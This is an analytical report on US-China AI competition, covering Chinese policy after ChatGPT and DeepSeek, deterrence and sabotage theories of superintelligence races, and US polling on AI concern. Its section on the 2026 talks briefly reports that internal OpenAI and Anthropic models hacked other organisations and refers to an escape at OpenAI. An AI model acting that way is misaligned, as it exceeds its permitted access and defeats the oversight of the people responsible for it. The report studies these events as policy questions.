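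Ministries had their own reasons for wanting a plan. Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, described the plan as a legacy of central planning rather than a moonshot, because it set dozens of goals but gave few details about how to reach them. They thought the Ministry of Science and Technology, whose influence was fading, had driven it. An analyst at the Council on Foreign Relations also saw the plan as an attempt by the ministry to regain control of high-tech policy.

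Companies were already spending on a larger scale than the state programmes whose budgets are known. In 2016 one government fund gave 2.78 billion yuan, about $404 million, to smart manufacturing projects. In October 2017 Alibaba announced $15 billion for research in AI and related fields such as quantum computing.

### The response to ChatGPT

Chinese developers were building large language models well before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023) covers 26 large Chinese models from 2020 to 2022, most of them for language. OpenAI had announced GPT-3 in May 2020, with 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Within a year, Huawei and its partners had a model with 207 billion. Inspur, another Chinese company, reported training a model with about 12% more computation than OpenAI had used for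 GPT-3. Chinese specialists were therefore already trying to match GPT-3 when most of the public had never heard of it.

The state was also involved through the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which the Ministry of Science and Technology and the Beijing government had set up in 2018. Ding and Xiao considered it China's most ambitious project aimed explicitly at artificial general intelligence (AGI).

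ChatGPT made AI development more urgent for Chinese companies. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, saw it as a possible threat and personally led the effort to build a competitor, according to Caixin's *China's AI Charge Part 1* (2023). Baidu was the first of China's technology giants to launch a rival chatbot. By October 2023 it had 45 million users, and Fortune (2023) described a wave of aggressive investment by Baidu, its large rivals and scores of startups. The state-run Global Times cited a government institute's count of 79 large language models launched in China in the three years to May 2023. Some of those models came out before ChatGPT, so the count overstates the reaction to it.

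Private investors behaved differently. American private investment in AI fell by 35.5% in 2022 and then rose by 22.1% in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release. Chinese private investment in AI fell by 41.3% in 2022, according to Computing's *AI investment falls for first time in a decade*, and by another 44.2% in 2023, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*. Together, those declines come to about two-thirds. New Electronics' *Funding for generative AI surges* gives China's 2023 total as $7.8 billion, against $67.2 billion in the United States.

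This fall in private investment is a serious problem for the view that a striking American advance automatically brings money into a rival's AI industry. Private investment doesn't include government subsidies or what Baidu and Alibaba spent on their own models, so total Chinese spending on AI may still have risen. Beijing had also been cracking down on technology companies, which would have discouraged investors whatever OpenAI did. Still, any private money that ChatGPT attracted to Chinese AI was too little to make up for the money that was leaving.

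In April 2023, a published summary of a meeting of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leaders, promoted the development of general AI for the first time. Heide points out in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* that the Chinese term can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. Jiang and Feng, of the South China Morning Post, translated it as AGI, which makes the statement sound more like an entry into a race. GPT-4 had come out about six weeks earlier, so we can't use the timing to separate its effect from ChatGPT's.

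Beijing's city government then planned to help developers by subsidising computing power, pooling machines from Alibaba's cloud business and a supercomputing centre, and assembling better training data. It also wanted independent groups to create tests for models, and it wanted researchers to work on making AI follow human intentions. It required security assessments for models that could influence public opinion on a large scale.

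ChatGPT made Chinese leaders both more supportive of AI and more cautious about it. In April 2023 the Politburo expressed support for AI but also called for preventing its risks. A month later, another party meeting stressed the need to assess the dangers and keep AI controllable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China calls for stronger security measures to deal with risks from AI* (2023). That summer, a vice minister of science predicted that ChatGPT would bring a "new industrial revolution", according to a translation archived by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

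### Policy and company strategy since 2025

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model close to the best American ones. China then invested heavily in AI startups, and the sums raised by new share listings in Hong Kong reached a five-year high in early 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Investors seem to have found a Chinese success more persuasive than an American one, since private investment had fallen in the year after ChatGPT's release. Chinese officials had also softened their attitudes to technology companies by then, so R1 may not have been the only cause.

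On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held its first study session on AI since 2018. CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) translates the official news agency's summary, the fullest public account of the session. Xi Jinping told the leadership to concentrate on advanced chips and basic software, where China depended on foreigners. He wanted AI development to be "strongly oriented toward applications" and promised help with taxes, government purchasing and education. He also warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning of dangers and respond to emergencies.

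In August 2025 the State Council followed with a policy called "AI Plus". Sheehan explains in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?* that it aims to spread AI through the economy, society and government, for instance in factories and health care. Its name and method come from the 2015 Internet Plus policy, so in this respect China was returning to an approach it had chosen before AlphaGo.

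Some Chinese companies have publicly aimed for AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2023 that he wanted to build it. In February 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors that AGI was the company's first goal, and Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan over three years on cloud computing and AI infrastructure. Such statements also help companies attract staff and investors, but the size of Alibaba's budget suggests it was serious about at least the computing.

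Chinese developers were already releasing major models every few months before any American company published detailed figures on AI research acceleration. Alibaba's Qwen3 came out in April 2025, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Zhipu's GLM-4.5 in July, and DeepSeek's V3.1 in August. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, and Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculates that Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best public closed models in early December.

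It is too early to see the effect of the 2026 figures in this record. Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared less than seven weeks after OpenAI published its numbers and updated a model that was already public. METR's assessment of Anthropic came out only on 5 November. If either disclosure changed a Chinese budget, the result would probably appear in 2027.

### Whether China is racing to the most advanced AI

Specialists disagree about what the Chinese government wants, and the April 2025 session shows why. In DigiChina's *Forum*, Kristy Loke concluded that Beijing thinks it can win the competition by adopting AI widely and doesn't see it as a race to AGI. She noted that after ChatGPT's release, the government had improved access to data and computing across the country rather than putting its main resources behind a few companies. Helen Toner found the summary of the session strikingly similar to older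 party statements. It mentioned neither large language models nor AGI, and the professor who briefed the leaders worked mainly on computer vision and pattern recognition.

Paul Triolo interpreted the same text as "game on for AI supremacy". He thought Chinese leaders saw falling behind as an existential threat, and that they increasingly believed the United States was racing to AGI to gain a decisive advantage over them. Johanna Costigan's view was between these. She argued that Chinese officials seem content for companies to build AGI if it is economically useful and reasonably safe.

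Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee in December 2025 that China was mobilising vast resources to catch up with America and surpass it. Chhabra's testimony, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025), cited as evidence Xi's admission in April that China lagged in basic theory and key technologies. But Xi's remedy, better chips and software, would help China whether it wanted to put AI in every factory or reach AGI first. Anthropic also competes with Chinese developers and was asking Congress for tighter chip controls.

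On present evidence, Loke's account fits the government better, and Triolo's may fit some of the companies. The AI Plus policy is the stronger evidence for Loke's account, because it commits ministries and local officials to spreading existing AI. The absence of AGI from the public summary proves little, because the summary could leave out a secret programme. If Loke is right, news that an American company has doubled its research speed gives Beijing only a modest reason to hurry. If Triolo is right, the leadership may be alarmed less by the speedup than by what it thinks America intends to do with its lead.

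### Chips, distillation and competition at home

American chip controls could also explain almost everything China has done on AI since 2022. Washington imposed broad restrictions on advanced chips in October 2022, less than two months before ChatGPT appeared, so a Chinese policy from 2023 could be a response to either. The emphasis on computing power in Beijing's city measures and on domestic chips in Xi's speech points more to the controls. However, some Chinese developers were short of computing power before the controls. In 2021, Alibaba cut a planned 120-day training run for one model to 35 days.

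Baidu was competing with Alibaba, Tencent and many startups as well as with OpenAI, and any of these Chinese companies could lose customers at home by waiting. This domestic competition determined how quickly they had to build, although they may have taken the idea of what to build from an American breakthrough.

American models have probably helped Chinese developers more than any published statistic has. Developers can train their own models on the outputs of stronger ones, a technique called distillation. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that in November Reuters examined more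 than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements, company disclosures and government documents, and found increasingly sophisticated uses of distillation as China tried to offset the chip controls.

Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July, according to Reuters. An American official told the agency that Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Distillation is common, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models to build competitors. Prominent American developers also build products on Chinese open models, according to *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026).

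Distillation requires access to a model, which a published speedup figure doesn't provide. If the American official is right, Washington could slow China more by policing access to models than by keeping speedup figures secret. Anthropic had tightened access to its models in September 2025, when it banned companies with majority Chinese ownership from using them anywhere in the world.

AlphaGo came too late to have started a policy from 2015, and ChatGPT came too late to have inspired models from 2021. It is much harder to know how China would have behaved in 2017 without AlphaGo or in 2023 without ChatGPT, so timing alone can't show how much either mattered. The professors' account of a "Sputnik moment" is unusually good evidence because they took part in the planning, though they may also have liked a dramatic story. Records of officials' discussions before they set budgets would be better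 evidence, but the Chinese government doesn't publish them.

### The talks of 2026

Visible dangers may have made China more willing to talk. In early 2025 Amodei told Jordan Schneider, host of the podcast ChinaTalk, that as he understood it, American delegations had found little Chinese interest in discussing AI safety. He expected the two countries to race by default, and thought only really compelling evidence of danger to both might change this. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their internal models had hacked other organisations. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) dates these disclosures to July, earlier than Axios' account of the escape at OpenAI.

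Xi's own warnings predate those disclosures, so the disclosures can't be the only cause. Still, in a 2026 speech at the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese initiative, he called for AI to be "always under human control". Around the start of September, a post by China's state broadcaster, widely taken as a signal of Beijing's conditions for talks, set out two principles. The first was to distinguish real security threats from mere technological competition. The second was that before asking China to restrict its models or disclose risks, America should prove that its rules bind its own companies, investigate those companies and subject them to outside audits.

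The second condition makes American openness useful in diplomacy. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued that the United States had already met most of it, since state attorneys general were investigating OpenAI and an Illinois law will require independent audits from January 2028. The embedded evaluators who began work that autumn could strengthen this argument, though the companies admitted them voluntarily. Toner thought America could influence China a great deal by honestly showing what it was observing and what it was doing about it. The think tank suggested opening the talks with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face incident and setting up a direct line for urgent AI safety problems.

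Washington's ideas were more modest. It wanted to discuss AI-directed cyberattacks and suggested that companies in both countries "police themselves". Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that after Trump and Xi met in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Such a channel could help each government learn of an accident sooner, but neither side would have to reveal how fast its companies' research is going.

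Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China repeated in its account that AI should always remain under human control. Xi had used almost the same words before the talks, so China's statement is weak evidence that the meeting changed its position. Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) pointed out that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

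## Whether visible acceleration deters rival states or provokes sabotage

Chinese leaders have so far responded to American AI advances with plans and budgets. Writers on national security worry about stronger reactions if one country seems close to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly everything. A government that expected a rival to dominate it might negotiate, hack the rival's data centres or even bomb them. Its choice would depend partly on how much of the rival's research it could see, but these writers disagree about whether seeing more would make it calmer.

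### Secrecy and a long lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for secrecy in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wanted American companies to protect their models' weights and their "algorithmic secrets", the technical ideas behind better models. He thought these secrets could be worth as much as a 10- to 100-fold increase in computing power, and that without better security the companies would leak crucial ones to China within two years. He was most afraid that China would steal a model able to automate AI research, because China could then start its own intelligence explosion and America's lead would vanish.

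Aschenbrenner wanted America to have a lead partly for safety. He argued that if it were one or two years ahead, it could spend some of that time making the technology safe, but with only a month or two it would have to rush. He accepted that strict security might slow American research by 10%, because he thought that was better than letting China copy everything.

Publishing a speedup doesn't reveal weights or methods, so his argument doesn't directly require companies to hide the speedup. But he also wrote that the "saving grace" for America's poor security was that China's leaders probably didn't yet take AGI seriously enough to spy as hard as they could. A credible speedup could change their minds, and so could his own essay, in which he said publicly that superintelligence would decide military power.

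Anthropic's *2028* (2026) also favours a long lead. In one future it describes, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones and pulling away. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, so companies in both countries skip safety tests and governments are afraid to regulate. To bring about the first, Anthropic proposes stopping China from smuggling chips, renting them abroad or distilling American models. It would let China see the lead, which it expected to be "a powerful deterrent to aggression" and to help America in talks about AI safety.

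Anthropic also predicted that the lead would compound, because more computing power produces better algorithms and AI does a growing share of the research. A Chinese official who believed this would have a reason to act early, since waiting would only weaken China. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners, one Chinese cybersecurity analyst compared China to a side still sharpening its swords while its opponent mounted a Gatling gun. Someone who sees the gap that way may well avoid a fight, but will also want comparable capabilities. The actual gap of about three months in December 2026 is much closer to Anthropic's second future than its first.

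### The threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, starts from the same fear of domination but relies on rivals being able to see and damage each other's projects. They called the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three steps, using the United States as the leader:

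1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if only America has superintelligence.
2. China therefore disrupts the American project, starting with cyberattacks and moving on, if necessary, to physical sabotage or missile strikes.
3. America slows down rather than risk a world war.

If both governments can foresee this, neither rushes. China must be able to see a dangerous project in time to stop it, and America must believe that China can see and reach it. If they then agree to slow down, each must be able to check on the other. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore wanted countries to build data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer civilians, and to avoid making them much harder to sabotage.

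Aschenbrenner wanted nearly the opposite, with data centres guarded like military bases and cut off from outside networks. Dubach writes in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that Aschenbrenner also wanted nuclear deterrence against strikes on the data centres. Delaney noted that someone who prefers MAIM might not want American companies to reach the highest level of cybersecurity, because rivals would then see less. The two approaches would work badly together. *Against racing to AGI* points out that if AI projects could resist hacking and other sabotage, a rival could threaten them only with missiles.

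Delaney put the chances of the three steps at 70%, 60% and 60%, each assuming the earlier steps happen. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that such threats or attacks would delay American AI by at least six months. These are one researcher's guesses, but they show that someone can find each step plausible and still doubt the conclusion.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, questioned whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. They argued that a country would lose its superintelligence project whether it gave in or was sabotaged for refusing, so it might as well try. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied that threats could still push a country towards less dangerous methods and make it spend on defences. If it defended its data centres anyway, its rivals would know it was hostile.

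The last part of this reply is a problem for companies, which also need strong security against thieves and terrorists. A rival that treats all strong security as a sign of hostility will often misread ordinary precautions.

Sabotage may also be too weak to stop a determined country. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis noted that the Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games he had seen, America and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the projects but didn't stop them. War games can't predict what governments will do, but these suggest that a visible race might lead to years of sabotage instead of restraint.

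### False alarms and true ones

Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments would often misjudge each other's progress. American spies might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service and mistake this for a race to superintelligence. They might also miss a real breakthrough in algorithms. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials because the company had needed much less computing infrastructure than American developers. Arnold also feared a spiral in which each side tries to attack first because it expects the other to.

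A simple example shows how much depends on what a government believes to begin with. Suppose it thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival is making a bid for dominance, and it will attack only if that chance rises above 40%. Its spies look for a warning sign that appears in 80% of real bids and 20% of harmless projects. If they see the sign, the chance of a real bid is

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 50%,

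so the government attacks. If they don't see it, the chance falls to about 6%.

| What the government can see | Chance it attacks a real bid | Chance it attacks a harmless project | Overall chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The unreliable warning sign | 80% | 20% | 32% |
| Everything | 100% | 0% | 20% |

A partial view is the most dangerous here, and half of the attacks it causes are mistakes. Suppose instead that the government is more frightened and will attack if the chance is above 15%. It then always attacks when it sees nothing, while the other two rows stay the same. Visibility therefore makes a country safer if its rival already assumes the worst, but puts it in more danger if its rival is complacent.

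The table leaves out deterrence. A country that knows its rival sees everything can avoid an attack by not making a bid. If the rival relies on the unreliable sign instead, a country that holds back still has a 20% chance of being attacked, so it gains less from restraint.

Hendrycks and Khoja agreed that false alarms raise the risk of war, but replied that this would be true of any race to superintelligence. They wanted inspections and regular talks to reduce the danger. This is a fair answer if governments already fear superintelligence, but if they don't, teaching them to prepare sabotage could create a new danger.

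Most governments still seem more complacent than panicked. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, thought policymakers would probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they had concrete evidence of it. That makes a preventive war less likely, though it also leads them to underestimate the danger of losing control of AI. Rendall and his co-authors found it hard to imagine America or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research, and thought an attack would be most likely if it became evident that the rival's AI was going through an intelligence explosion. In that case, accurate information about the rival's progress could start a war.

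Burdette and Demelash studied the same danger for the American think tank RAND in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. In an excerpt from the conclusions, they write that uncertainty about AGI might make the pressure to attack especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks over a distant or unclear threat. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, took the paper to mean that people who work on AI policy face a dilemma, because explaining powerful AI to governments may make war more likely, while staying silent leaves them hoping that the technology will bring stability when it arrives.

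Governments regard data centres as targets. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. Because that conflict was already under way, the strikes are weak evidence that a country would start one over AI research.

### Whether a research speedup could be a red line

Deterrence is easier if both sides know what will trigger a response. Hendrycks and Khoja proposed a red line at fully autonomous AI research, in which huge numbers of AIs build the next generation with no people involved. They thought most forecasts showed this research taking months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act.

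Abecassis objected that AI speeds up research smoothly, so there may be no clear moment at which a company crosses the line. The company could hand tasks to AI one after another, none of them important enough to justify an attack. Once the automation was complete, rivals might have too little time to respond. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrasted this with a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable and usually visible in time to respond.

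The figures published in 2026 support the objection. Suppose the United States and China had agreed to keep AI progress below twice its old speed. METR's central estimate for Anthropic was just under that limit, but the margin of error extended well above it. An American official could have cited the assessment to deny that Anthropic had crossed the limit, and a Chinese official could have cited it to insist that Anthropic had.

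A rule that people must choose the experiments would be clearer than a number, but someone inside the company would have to check it. Hendrycks and his co-authors expected the threat of sabotage to help countries demand such inspections. Abecassis found this circular, because a country can't credibly threaten to punish a breach it could detect only through those inspections.

Hendrycks and Khoja answered that a threat can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that they might respond to a very destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. But everyone would notice if the power grid went down, while people outside a company might not notice if its researchers stopped making the last few decisions. The example therefore supports vague red lines only for events that rivals can detect.

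Abecassis preferred to draw the line much earlier, at advanced chip production or large concentrations of computing power. Rivals could monitor these without knowing how fast a company's research was moving. But such limits would be less useful if automated research let companies make much better models with the same chips, which DeepSeek's success suggests is possible.

### How a drive for dominance could provoke a race

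*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to. If the winner could overpower every other country's military, its rivals have good reason to spy on the project or attack it. Successful spying would let them keep up, so the leader would gain little, and they may use force if spying fails.

Katzke and Futerman thought America could race without a serious risk of war in only three situations. First, China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it wouldn't be racing, and America would have less reason to race. Second, America might hide its progress, but they doubted that it could conceal the data centres, the energy use and the researchers' movements. Third, China might think it could still win, but then the race would be too close for America to slow down for safety. This is a serious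 problem for Aschenbrenner and Anthropic, because a lead long enough to make AI safe would also give China time to see that it was losing.

Katzke and Futerman described the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back if it expects the other to do so. Correcting an apparent misprint in their table, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. When a country thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is p, holding back is the better choice if

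10p ≥ 2p + 1 × (1 − p),

which is true whenever p is at least 1/9, or about 11%. Very modest evidence of restraint would be enough. But if holding back together were worth only 3, p would have to be at least 50%. If racing alone were worth 12, a country would race whatever it expected its rival to do.

Katzke and Futerman therefore disagree with Aschenbrenner largely about what a lone winner would gain. They thought winning was worth little because the winner might lose control of its AI, or a few people might use the AI to take over the country. Aschenbrenner thought the winner could protect democracy and then set the rules for everyone else.

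They also expected a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from ordinary commercial AI, so inspectors would not need to see much else. That looks less likely now because Anthropic and OpenAI are automating research while selling AI to the public, and can move the same chips between research and serving customers.

A government can make a rival doubt its restraint just by announcing that it intends to win. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. Futerman argued in *Against Aschenbrenner* that essays like *Situational Awareness* make the dangerous world they describe more likely. Rendall and his co-authors thought China was not clearly racing but might feel forced to if people kept telling it that a race was under way.

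China's government has mostly promoted the use of AI across its economy, so it has not visibly reacted in this way. But Washington hasn't fully committed to a race either. It has loosened some chip controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Nobody yet knows how Beijing would respond to a national project whose stated goal was to get superintelligence first.

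### When each prediction would hold

A visible lead should deter a rival that cannot catch up, cannot do much damage, and expects to survive if it loses. The third condition may be the hardest to meet. Delaney suggested that America could require its AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, but doubted that any promise would bind a country strong enough to ignore everyone else.

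Threats of sabotage would produce restraint only if a bid for dominance were visible for months and sabotage could seriously delay it. The country making the bid would also have to prefer a slowdown to a war. Large data centres are currently easy to find and many AI companies have weak security, which makes detection and sabotage easier. But a rival can see the buildings much more easily than it can tell how much research AI is doing inside them.

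Visible acceleration would provoke a rival that believed the first country to reach superintelligence would win everything and that still had time to catch up or attack. China probably has the time, but it is much less clear whether its leaders hold that belief. For now, a published speedup seems more likely to lead to extra spending or spying than to an attack. That could change if the speedup kept growing and American officials described it as a route to military dominance. Experts also disagree about when the danger is greatest. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection edited by Mitre, Horowitz and colleagues, discusses both the ambiguous period before AGI and the race itself.

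Some RAND researchers would try to make it matter less which country wins the AI race. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, blamed the danger of an all-out race on the expectation that the first country to reach AGI will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They proposed deterring conflict by making America's AI industry more resilient. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommended combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. A country that expects to withstand whatever its rival builds has less reason to attack when it learns that the rival's research has sped up.

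## Whether visible AI progress led the public to press for caution

Voters at home could also slow a race. If they learn that AI is advancing dangerously fast, they may demand limits that no company or country would choose by itself. This works only if people worry, officials respond, and developers then slow down. The best test so far is 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 let anyone see how quickly AI was improving.

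### The alarm of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter. Its signatories asked all developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if companies refused. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and Elon Musk, who announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months later.

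On 16 May Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government should consider licensing the most powerful models. Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Amodei and Bengio testified at another Senate hearing in July.

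President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It required developers to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, more than any known model had used, and to share the results of their safety tests. On 1 and 2 November, Britain hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm.

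### How opinion changed

The clearest evidence on American opinion comes from the Pew Research Center (2026), which has repeatedly asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In the survey of 12 to 18 December 2022, 38% were more concerned and 15% were more excited. In the next survey, from 31 July to 6 August 2023, 52% were more concerned and 10% were more excited. Pew used the same wording and interviewed about 11,000 people each time, so the 14-point rise in concern is far too large to be chance.

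The first of these surveys began 12 days after ChatGPT's release, before most people had tried it. Pew had asked a slightly different version of the question in November 2021, when 37% were more concerned, so opinion was probably stable before ChatGPT came out.

Concern about AI rose both among people who had heard a lot about it and among those who had heard a little. Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023) reports an increase from 31% to 47% in the first group and from 39% to 58% in the second. The share of people who had heard a lot also grew, but this alone doesn't explain the overall rise. That group was the less concerned of the two in both surveys, so its growth alone would have lowered the total.

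Concern about AI also rose in Britain. YouGov (2023) asked people to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. The share choosing AI rose from 7% in February 2022 to 17% shortly after the extinction statement, and no other cause gained. Support for government contingency plans against AI and robots rose 20 points in a year to 64%. But far more people, 55%, still chose nuclear war, and people did not think extinction in their lifetimes was any more likely than before.

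Two other pollsters asked Americans harsher questions. YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults in April 2023 how concerned they were that AI would end the human race. Gallup (2023) first asked whether AI does more harm than good in May, in a survey of 5,458 adults.

| Year | Pew: more concerned than excited | Gallup: AI does more harm than good | YouGov: very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race |
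|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 38% (December) | not asked | not asked |
| 2023 | 52% (August) | 40% (May) | 46% (April), 43% (November) |
| 2024 | 51% (August) | 31% (May) | 36% (December) |
| 2025 | 50% (June) | 31% | 37% (March), 43% (June) |
| 2026 | 52% (June) | 39% (May) | 45% (April) |

General unease about AI rose in 2023 and stayed high, while stronger fears faded in 2024 and had returned by 2026. Both trends can be true, because someone who feared extinction in 2023 and only unemployment in 2024 could have been more concerned than excited in both years.

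The fall in 2024 is well supported. Gallup (2024) interviewed 5,835 people, and the nine-point drop it found is too big to be explained by sampling error. The YouGov series' low of 36%, reported in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*, comes from a poll of only 1,110 people, but the next poll found almost the same figure.

YouGov's numbers are otherwise weaker evidence than Pew's because anyone can sign up for its panel. Its first reading also came straight after a question about a six-month pause on AI, which 69% supported. That question mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", which could have frightened people into more worried answers. However, YouGov got roughly the same result when it changed the survey later that month.

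### Whether developers slowed down

Officials responded within months, but nothing they did in 2023 limited how fast companies could develop AI. They required companies to report large training runs, but not to stop them. Developers released one model after another over the same months.

| Months of 2023 | Pressure for caution | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | Pause letter | Microsoft announces a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI; OpenAI releases GPT-4 and Anthropic releases Claude |
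| April to June | First Senate hearing; extinction statement | Google releases PaLM 2 and says it is training a more advanced model, Gemini |
| July to September | Seven companies promise the White House to test models before release; concern reaches 52% | Anthropic releases Claude 2, Meta releases Llama 2 and Musk launches xAI; Amazon agrees to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic |
| October to December | Executive order; Bletchley summit | xAI releases Grok, OpenAI releases GPT-4 Turbo and Google releases Gemini |

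Nobody released a model clearly stronger than GPT-4 in the six months after the letter, but this gap would probably have occurred without the letter. Developers usually needed many months to build a new generation of models. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, though Google was already training Gemini.

Investors also moved quickly. American private investment in AI was about $12 billion higher in 2023 than in 2022. According to Stanford HAI's annual index, worldwide investment in generative AI, which produces text and images, reached $25.2 billion, nearly eight times the 2022 figure. The index also lists 149 new foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT, more than twice as many as in 2022. Total private investment in AI fell worldwide, so investors were moving money towards generative AI, which had just impressed the public.

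The progress that worried the public therefore also attracted capital, and the capital affected development more that year. Investment might have grown even faster without the alarm, but nobody can observe that. This is also better evidence about the effects of products, which investors could see people paying for, than about the effects of research figures.

### Why officials could change course

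On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. The next month, Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that worrying about safety would not win the AI future. Public opinion hadn't prompted these moves. In Pew's surveys, 51% were more concerned than excited about AI five months before the revocation, and 50% were five months after it.

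Many people worry about AI without voting on it. In May and June 2026, the American magazine *The Argument* polled 3,008 registered voters. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters polled named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who expected extinction did not name AI, so a politician who ignores them runs little risk. The article's title goes too far, since these voters may care a great deal but think that other problems are more urgent or that AI is impossible to stop.

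Voters who do care about AI have no obvious party to choose. In a late September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% thought neither could do a good job (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Many also doubt that the federal government could regulate AI properly. The share who were confident that it could was 39% in 2023 and 36% in 2026, when Fox News repeated the question (RealClearPolling, 2026, *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*).

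Biden's policy was also easy to undo because it was an executive order, which a later president can cancel without a vote in Congress. Legislators were less willing to limit regulation. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Some senators were defending their states' powers rather than asking for slower AI, but the vote meant that states could still pass AI laws.

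### Safety frameworks and SB 53

Company safety frameworks stayed in place after the change of president. In these frameworks, a developer sets its own rules for which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. That same month, at the Seoul follow-up to the Bletchley summit, 16 companies promised to publish such rules.

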